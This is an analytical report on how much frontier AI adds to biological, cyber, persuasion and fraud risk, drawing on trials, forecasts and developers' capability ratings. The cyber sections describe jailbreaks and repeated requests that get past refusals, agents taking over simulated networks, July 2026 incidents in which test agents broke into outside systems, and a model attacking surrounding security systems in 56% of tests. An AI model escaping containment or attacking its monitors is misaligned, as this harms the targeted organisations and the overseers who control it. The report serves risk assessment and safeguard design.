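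The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that this estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. In the second case, the median expert thought the risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies kept the weights of their most capable models private and protected those models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

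The share of the added risk that these measures remove is:

(1.25% − 0.4%) ÷ (1.25% − 0.3%) = 89%

Starting from 1.5% instead would give 92%, but the experts' 0.4% does not come from the virology test scenario that the 1.5% belongs to. Even the 89% is only calculated from the median answers to separate questions. It reflects what experts believed about safeguards that were not fully in place, and nobody had measured how well those safeguards work together.

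The experts expected AI to reach that score on the virology test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. That didn't necessarily raise the risk to 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that any AI able to match the best virologists on a test could also guide a novice through laboratory work. The Boston trial found little sign that the models of the time could do this.

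The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, although o3 had already reached the score that the earlier experts associated with 1.5%. This suggests that the test result worried people less once it had happened, but the evidence is weak because the two surveys asked mostly different people. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

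Sixty-five of the 77 answered again after learning the Boston results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the people with AI succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. Like Righetti's model, these forecasts imply that a large gain in the laboratory produces a much smaller increase in total risk.

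The surveys also give some reason to doubt experts' estimates of the inputs. The median virologist expected 30% of the Boston participants without AI and 40% of those with it to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Superforecasters were much closer, with 8% and 16%, though the differences between the two groups of forecasters could be due to chance. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts did. In the 2025 study, the two groups gave similar answers.

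Righetti's model gives results similar to the forecasts but does not independently confirm them, because Righetti co-authored the 2025 forecasting study and used its survey to set some of his inputs. The two also estimate different things. His model covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups, whereas the forecasts include laboratory accidents, which safeguards against attackers would not prevent.

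### Safeguards inside the model

Refusals and classifiers aim to stop people from getting the help that produces the uplift. At best, they would prevent the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's model, but not the 2,000 that would occur without AI. If the forecasters' 89% reduction applied to his estimate, about 1,300 of the added deaths would remain each year.

The evidence doesn't show whether classifiers achieve anything like this. Most novices in the computer-based biology study from the previous section had little trouble with safeguards, but they used 2025 models, and safeguards have since become stricter. Tests of refusals measure how often filters block legitimate scientists, and some measure how well filters spot hidden hazards, but none measures how many determined attackers would give up. Companies can also monitor accounts over time and cut off suspicious users, as Anthropic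 did in 2026.

How well these safeguards work may depend on how persistent attackers are. Righetti estimates that, of the people who would spend a month trying to make a virus, 32% would continue for at least three months and only 8% for a year. But in the survey he used, the most persistent people accounted for most of the implied successes. Among graduates, the median answers implied that 63% of successes would come from those willing to work for at least a year. A filter that stops 90% of casual users might therefore prevent far fewer than 90% of attacks, because the people most likely to succeed are also patient enough to look for a way around it.

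The same figures suggest that AI would add many attackers only if it helped people succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up. A safeguard that only slowed these people down could therefore prevent much of the uplift, even if it didn't keep any fact secret.

Most of these measures fail for open-weight models. The forecasters assumed that developers would keep the weights of the most capable models private, so their estimate of 0.4% doesn't apply to a world with equally capable open models. The institute's summary gives only the combined effect of private weights, protection against jailbreaks and DNA screening, so it doesn't show how much screening alone would help.

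### DNA screening

Screening DNA orders can stop attackers whether or not they use AI. In Righetti's model, if better screening halved every group's chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, the yearly risk would fall from about 1.05% to 0.5% with AI and from 0.15% to less than 0.1% without it.

The screening that Righetti described in 2025 was patchy. Governments had issued guidelines, but companies had no legal duty to follow them. Many but not all companies screened orders, and their methods varied. One team reported getting disguised orders past the checks. An industry body disputed the team's methods but acknowledged a gap in screening that it could not yet close.

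Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. The median expert in the survey thought that only 10% of science graduates could obtain the DNA for a dangerous virus, even if screening were not mandatory. A large group gave much higher figures, and some cited private tests of the screening system. These tests are hard to evaluate because they are unpublished, but experts who have seen screening fail may know more about its weaknesses.

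Screening is also least effective against trained biologists, because they can give a plausible reason for an unusual order. This is one reason Righetti gives them a 67% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, compared with 26% for graduates. Biologists account for most of the risk he estimates without AI, so stricter checks on orders might reduce that risk less than they reduce the risk from novices.

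### Detection and medical response

Police have a mixed record against people who plan attacks alone. In one American study that Righetti cites, lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. Yet many lone attackers tell someone about their plans, with estimates ranging from 21% to 76% depending on what researchers count. Finding an attacker's laboratory may be harder. American authorities didn't know about an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, until a building violation led them to it.

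Quarantines, treatments and vaccines can still prevent an epidemic after a release, or reduce the number of deaths. Governments have contained several outbreaks of Ebola but failed to contain Covid-19. Many countries stockpile smallpox vaccine, which reduces the threat from that virus but not from a new one.

Medical defences would also help with natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. Covid-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths in three years, so reducing the toll of a similar epidemic by a tenth would save about two million lives. A government could justify much of the spending on these defences even if AI never helped anyone make a virus. They are therefore a safer investment than a safeguard whose only benefit depends on how much uplift AI provides, which is uncertain.

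### When one failure defeats several defences

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an attacker gets through only where the holes line up. If classifiers stop 70% of attackers and DNA screening stops 70% of the rest, only 9% get through both. But if the same skilled and patient people can defeat both, 30% get through.

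AI could make defences fail together. A model that helps with laboratory work might also help its user avoid DNA screening, which Righetti's test of planning ability covers. Suppose someone releases such a model with open weights, so the classifiers no longer stop anyone, and its advice reduces the share of attackers stopped by screening from 70% to 40%. Then 60% get through, nearly seven times as many as when both defences worked independently.

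Medical defences are less likely to fail for the same reason, because a hospital can treat patients whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none at all. The exception would be a model that helped people find a virus that existing vaccines don't stop. Developers would need to test for that ability separately, because a trial in which novices copy a known virus can't reveal it.

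## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity

Uplift should be easier to measure in cybersecurity than in biology, because researchers can safely rehearse a cyberattack from start to finish, which they can't do with an epidemic. They build a private network, leave flaws in it and let people or AI models try to break in, and they can easily tell who succeeded. But by the time RAND published a large trial in May 2026, AI agents could already do the trial's tasks almost unaided, so comparing people with and without AI had become much less useful.

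### People with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A randomly chosen half could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

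The challenges formed three complete attack chains. AI made little measurable difference to how many people finished them, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain can miss statistical significance in a trial of this size. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 38% of the first group and 20% of the second finished. The gap would have a standard error of about 10 points, so it would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with a standard error of about 14 points. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that novices gain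 more than technical participants, and it doesn't show that novices gain nothing.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it mainly gave them basic skills or enough encouragement to continue, and did less to improve their work throughout. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. Because these figures cover only people who finished, they would understate the gain in speed for novices if AI enabled some weaker, slower ones to finish.

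The models refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured models with at least some of their safeguards working, unlike the Boston biology trial, in which developers had switched off the relevant classifiers. That makes it a better guide to what an ordinary customer could do in 2025 than to what someone could do with the same models after removing the safeguards.

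A hacking contest produced the opposite pattern to the RAND trial, in which novices gained more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams with AI agents competed against 958 without them in a three-day contest. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among the elite, while less-skilled teams fared worse. Teams were not randomly assigned, so those with agents may have differed in other ways, but the contest is still a reason not to treat the RAND result as established.

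### Models working alone

RAND then repeated the same challenges without human participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave plain instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

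AISI built a harder test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

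AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. A gap that large between the two versions would appear more than a third of the time even if they were equally good. The later version also completed a second network in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because the first version couldn't complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones too, in three of ten attempts.

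AISI also measures cyber tasks by how long an expert would take to do them, and estimates the longest tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't yet tell whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, maintains that these abilities follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump.

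AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone has already given it access. The results don't show that a model can take over a well-run company's network, because AISI's networks had no staff watching for intruders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, an attacker would avoid expulsion only 19% of the time, and the success rate would fall from three in ten to about six in a hundred.

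The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described AI systems as even less capable a few months earlier. TechInformed quotes its finding that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", because AI systems lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. Mythos Preview's results in simulations have since made part of that finding out of date. It is not yet known whether the model can recover from errors while defenders are trying to remove it.

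### Why the results are compatible

The people in the RAND trial used chatbots, so they had to describe what was on their screens, copy out the suggested commands, and notice when the advice was wrong, which the Boston novices also found difficult. An agent runs the command itself, reads the error message and tries again. The models had also improved between the two RAND studies, so the result from Sperisen and colleagues doesn't show how much the better model and the use of an agent each contributed. Together, they removed most of the work that people had failed at.

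Comparing people who have AI with people who don't makes little sense once the agent does everything, because the success rate "with AI" is then the agent's own rate, whoever starts it. If that rate is 30%, a novice who would never succeed alone gains 30 percentage points, while an expert who succeeds 90% of the time alone would lose 60 points by leaving the work to the agent. A trial that made this comparison would mostly measure how skilled its participants already were.

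A measure of uplift per attempt would miss a large increase in the number of attacks. In an invented example, an expert who spends 20 hours on each attempt and succeeds half the time makes two attempts in a 40-hour week and breaks into one network. With agents that succeed only 30% of the time, the same expert could start 100 attempts a week and break into 30 networks. Uplift per attempt, the ratio of the two success rates, is 0.6, so AI appears to make the expert worse, but successful attacks have risen thirtyfold. In the formula for expected harm, AI has raised the number of attempts while lowering the chance that each one succeeds.

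More useful measurements would include the cost of each success, how much human help an agent needs and how many people can access it. The baseline also has to change from an unaided person to an attacker using the best model already available. Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale, completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview completed six more on average and raised the rate of complete takeovers from zero to three in ten.

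### Whether cheaper models find the same flaws

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a different ability, finding zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about), which neither of AISI's networks was built to test. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of them across every major operating system and web browser. If cheap public models could find the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview from the public would achieve little.

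In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, tested eight small or cheap models on two of Anthropic's published examples. Fort gave each model the relevant piece of code and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the simpler flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw, in OpenBSD, another operating system.

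Picking out the right piece of code in advance removed much of the difficulty, because an operating system contains an enormous number of pieces. The models also raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs when Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. If a program had 10,000 pieces of code and ten real flaws, a model with that error rate would raise more than 6,600 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 670 would be real. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because repaired code looks a lot like the flawed version.

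The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to Anthropic's method. It gave coding agents, including some that used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and told them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. AISLE's *System Over Model* then reported that a small program of its own could scan a whole codebase with models as small as those in AISLE's first test, and that the program had found the FreeBSD flaw again. For OpenBSD, it listed only candidate flaws.

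These results are consistent if cheap models need a well-designed program around them to divide the code and check the answers. A skilled attacker could write such a program, while a novice would depend more on a model like Mythos Preview. That difference may not last, because AISLE published its program for anyone to use.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. The Decoder notes that AISLE's report and a second one like it leave open whether Mythos is better at this. Fort asked his models to reason about exploits but didn't have them build any. If cheap models can find flaws but not exploit them, restricting the best models hurts attackers more than defenders, because defenders can often repair a flaw without a working exploit.

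### Patching before attackers catch up

A software maker can find a flaw with the same model an attacker would use, repair it once and send the repair to every customer. This advantage for defenders has no close equivalent in biology. Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws and, according to Fort, promised them up to $100 million in free use. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, of which Mythos Preview had found 271. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw. But other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so this result is weak evidence of what the model would find in less-examined software.

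AI can also save defenders labour. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that overstretched security teams could use AI to detect intruders, repair flaws and respond to incidents. These gains depend on having a security team, which many small organisations lack.

Restricting access is meant to give defenders time. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then, for defensive work, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers get a model that refuses more. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 41% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A low failure rate per request does not stop a persistent attacker. If ten attempts by the same person were independent, at least one would get through 59% of the time, though real attempts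 are not independent and an account that makes ten may attract attention.

These restrictions also shut out defenders. By the end of June 2026, the Trump administration had cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then allowed it only for organisations the government approved, and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a preview. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that companies without access still have much to fear from AI-powered attacks, but that other tools were already rivalling these models at finding serious flaws. One of them, AISLE, had found six of the 18 most recently disclosed flaws in curl. A hospital that can't get the best model may therefore still have a reasonable substitute, provided it has staff to run it.

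Open-weight models limit how long any restriction can work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model at cyber tasks, matched closed models released four months earlier when tested on short tasks. On simulated networks, the lag was just under seven months. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If it stayed at four to seven months, open models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI does not predict this, because its tests can't show whether open developers will repeat such a large jump.

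Delaying attackers' access to a capable model by a few months can greatly reduce the number of computers they can exploit. Suppose a company issues a repair one month after a restricted model finds a flaw, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month. If attackers get an equally good open model seven months after the flaw is found, 1.6% of computers are still vulnerable, compared with 12.5% if they get it after four months. But some computers, such as old factory and hospital equipment, never receive repairs. If these make up 5% of the total, the figures rise to 6.5% and 17%, and stay above 5% however long the delay.

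AI most clearly helps attackers against computers that nobody updates. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Unskilled attackers used to need someone else to write the exploit. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can now attack many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

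### Arguments about the balance

Some researchers expect AI to favour defence. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI is good at detection and bad at deception. A long intrusion depends on looking like normal activity, so an attacker who can't deceive the defenders gets caught.

Others expect AI to help attackers more. Just Security argues that people have historically found and exploited flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and that autonomous agents could widen this gap and remove the shortage of skilled operators that limits attacks today. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that unreliable AI hurts defenders more. If a defender's agent wrongly shuts down a payment system, it causes the damage it was supposed to prevent, whereas a criminal whose agent fails can try another target.

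These arguments apply to different victims. Maschmeyer's is strongest for a bank with good monitoring, where an intruder must stay hidden for weeks. The argument about slow repairs is strongest for a small firm with old software and nobody watching the network. AISI's simulations also resemble this kind of firm. AI may therefore make well-defended organisations safer and poorly defended ones less safe. Total harm would depend on how many poorly defended organisations there are and how much other people rely on them.

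The worst attacks may depend more on expert labour than on any single flaw. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) concludes that a shortage of human experts is the main reason known cyber operations have rarely achieved the large strategic effects people expected, and that AI will ease this shortage. If so, the number of AI agents a government can run at once may matter more than whether each one is better than a human.

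### Evidence from real attacks

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, cites state-sponsored campaigns in which AI agents carried out significant parts of the work on their own. These campaigns show that such attacks are possible outside a laboratory. They don't show whether AI has increased the total harm, because the same governments might have attacked the same targets with human staff.

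Counting attacks that involve AI would not settle the question either. Some would have happened anyway, and nobody records the attacks that failed because AI had already helped fix a flaw. The number of newly reported flaws reached a record in 2025, but it is just as ambiguous, since it rises when defenders search harder. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity. It would help identify the attacks that depended on AI, but not those that AI prevented.

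When a model is released early to only some organisations, researchers could study how much it helps defenders by comparing break-ins and losses at those organisations with the figures for similar ones that had to wait. The early group would probably have better security to begin with, so researchers would also have to compare each organisation with its own earlier record. The result would still be closer to the net effect than that of any test on a simulated network.

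### What moved the official ratings

In July 2026, AI agents that developers were testing entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating for cybersecurity less than two months later, so it would be easy to assume that the shock of the incidents produced the rating. The dates give only partial support to that idea:

| Date | OpenAI's judgement or event |
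|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is below High, but OpenAI expects models to reach High soon |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model OpenAI treats as High |
| July 2026 | The incidents |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |

The High rating came five months before the incidents, so they can't explain it. OpenAI had predicted in November 2025 that its models would soon reach that level. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

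OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the February decision. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's minimum scores on all three of its tests, which covered professional hacking challenges, consistency in attacking web applications, and complete operations in a simulated network. OpenAI wrote that passing was necessary but not sufficient for High, and that it could not be certain the model had the relevant abilities. It applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule those abilities out, as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology.

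On some tests, the new model was little better than the previous one. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the consistency test, it scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 runs, which could easily be chance. The two models performed equally well on the professional challenges. A fixed threshold can separate models with similar abilities, so the move to High in February does not mean that the danger suddenly increased.

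Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. But OpenAI said in its announcement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A reader who saw only Altman's post would have thought the rating was a measured result, when it was a precaution.

The evidence for the Critical rating is stronger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical, citing expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence. Because Astra might have seen ExploitBench's problems during training, the company built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6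 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working exploits.

These results bear directly on OpenAI's definition of Critical, and Astra was not one of the models involved in the July incidents. If fear had driven the rating, OpenAI would more likely have based it on the incidents or on vague statements about risk. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results, and the incidents may have made its staff test harder or accept "cannot rule out" sooner. Outsiders would see little evidence of an availability cascade inside a company.

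The incidents' effect on containment is much clearer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incidents and the early evidence about Astra as two separate reasons for urgency. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused some training for two weeks. It also expanded monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The incidents and the evidence about Astra also led OpenAI to plan a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework.

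Press coverage and politicians tended to combine the August finding with security incidents. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the finding as the latest sign of advancing abilities after other models had escaped their test environments. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, linked it to a "wave of security incidents" and to lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. This is the expected effect of salience, although lawmakers also had good reason to respond to real break-ins.

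Combining them confuses what a model can do with what it does without being asked. OpenAI tested for unrequested attacks by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A model can therefore become more useful to a human attacker while becoming less likely to attack on its own, so the July incidents are poor evidence about how much Astra would help a criminal.

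OpenAI also has commercial reasons both to avoid a Critical rating and to want one. The rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, and an official finding that a model can break into well-protected systems also advertises the model to the people who defend those systems.

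Both ratings rest on capability tests, which *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) considers insufficient for judging risk, so neither measures marginal risk. OpenAI compared Astra with its previous model. To estimate what Astra adds, it would have to compare attackers using Astra with attackers using the best model already available for download, on monitored networks running software of typical age.

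## Persuasion, fraud, sexual deepfakes and nuclear weapons as test cases

Persuasion, fraud, sexual deepfakes and nuclear weapons are better test cases than biological weapons and cyberattacks for whether developers choose which AI capabilities to restrict by dread or by measured effect. People fear both biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tests of both have produced worrying results, so either explanation would fit. If developers went by dread, help with nuclear weapons would be at the top of every list. The other three would rank much higher than they do if developers went by measured effect, because AI is demonstrably good at changing people's minds and criminals already use it to cheat and humiliate people.

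Neither explanation fits OpenAI's decisions in April 2025, when it removed nuclear weapons and persuasion from its tracked capabilities and did not add fraud or sexual deepfakes.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

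| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public (132) | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters (56) | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | About eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
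| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which topics to use, and the best of them could win £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

AI seems to be more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

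The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

AI's effect was therefore about three times as large as the canvassers', but total donations differed by a smaller ratio. If the control group gave 30 pence on average, for example, the averages would be 51 pence with AI and 37 pence with the canvassers. The threefold ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects is estimated more precisely, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

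Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

This is still far better evidence of an effect than there is for biological weapons, where only nine people completed the core tasks in the largest laboratory trial. The AI was also compared with trained professionals, a more demanding baseline than a search engine. Ranked by measured effect alone, persuasion would be near the top of the lists.

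### From one conversation to an election

A persuasive conversation is a long way from a changed election result. In a race between two candidates, a rough estimate is:

change in the margin = 2 × voters reached × share who switch × share of the effect left on polling day

The factor of 2 is there because each switched vote takes one from one candidate and gives one to the other. In an invented example, 10 million people vote, a campaign gets 100,000 of them to have a long conversation with its AI, and 3% of those switch sides. If they vote straight away, the margin changes by 6,000 votes, or 0.06% of the total. If only 14% of the effect remains by polling day, roughly the share of AI's effect on opinions that lasted until the follow-up survey, the margin changes by 840 votes. That would decide only an extremely close election, and a rival with the same AI could cancel it out.

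The experiments don't provide the 3% figure, because a 13-point shift on an agreement scale doesn't show how many people would vote differently. Opinions of well-known candidates may also be harder to move than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that before the 2024 American election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to ten points.

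The hardest part for a campaign is getting people to talk to its AI. The researchers paid participants for these conversations, and note that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem. If it tilted its answers to 3 million of the 10 million voters and 3% of them switched, the margin would change by 180,000 votes, or 1.8%. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that AI suppliers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models promote. A developer's safeguards against misuse by customers wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would be the one misusing the model.

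### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and others kept it

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. OpenAI bans using its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use in campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It also supports C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from, and state laws on the same subject.

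Some of these remedies fit the problem poorly. A record of origin can help people recognise a fake photograph, but the AI in the experiments persuaded people with text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. OpenAI can't enforce its rules on someone who uses another developer's open-weight model.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, founder of a group that makes tools to detect AI-manipulated media, said it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping a risk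 just as their models approached it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a research category. This objection is strong because OpenAI created those categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but that it can't yet test rigorously, and AI that could influence elections seems to fit that description. OpenAI published no estimate to show why persuasion couldn't cause harm on that scale.

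A safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously defended the decision, partly because developers find persuasion hard to evaluate before release. Google DeepMind's research gives this some support. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people's beliefs and choices, for example about investments or dietary supplements. Success on one subject didn't predict success on another, and the models were least effective on health. So a developer can measure manipulation but would need many tests. King also cautions that laboratory results don't necessarily predict what people do elsewhere.

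Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls that threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so that it adds expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company recommends protecting such a model against theft at the same level as one that reaches its CBRN or cyber threshold. It sees no need for stronger protection, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

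Both companies therefore expect much of the defence to come from outside the model. OpenAI treats this as a reason to take persuasion off its list, and Google DeepMind as a reason to limit the safeguards.

According to CSET, the EU's Code of Practice also requires developers who follow it to always assess manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) considers the code's wording too abstract and wants it to name specific threats to elections, such as voter suppression.

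The high bar for severity best explains why OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, and legal duties explain why it returned in the company's second list of May 2026. Measurability is a weaker explanation for the removal, since researchers can measure persuasion better than they can measure help with biological weapons. They can't yet measure the harm to an election, but nobody has measured the harm from an AI-assisted epidemic either.

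### Fraud

A model that can persuade people to give to charity could also persuade them to send money to a criminal. Scams that involve befriending the victim over a long period used to require many human workers, and AI can do much of that work.

People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, and almost $21 billion in 2025. About 22,000 of the roughly one million complaints in 2025 involved AI, and they accounted for almost $900 million, or about 4%, of the losses reported that year.

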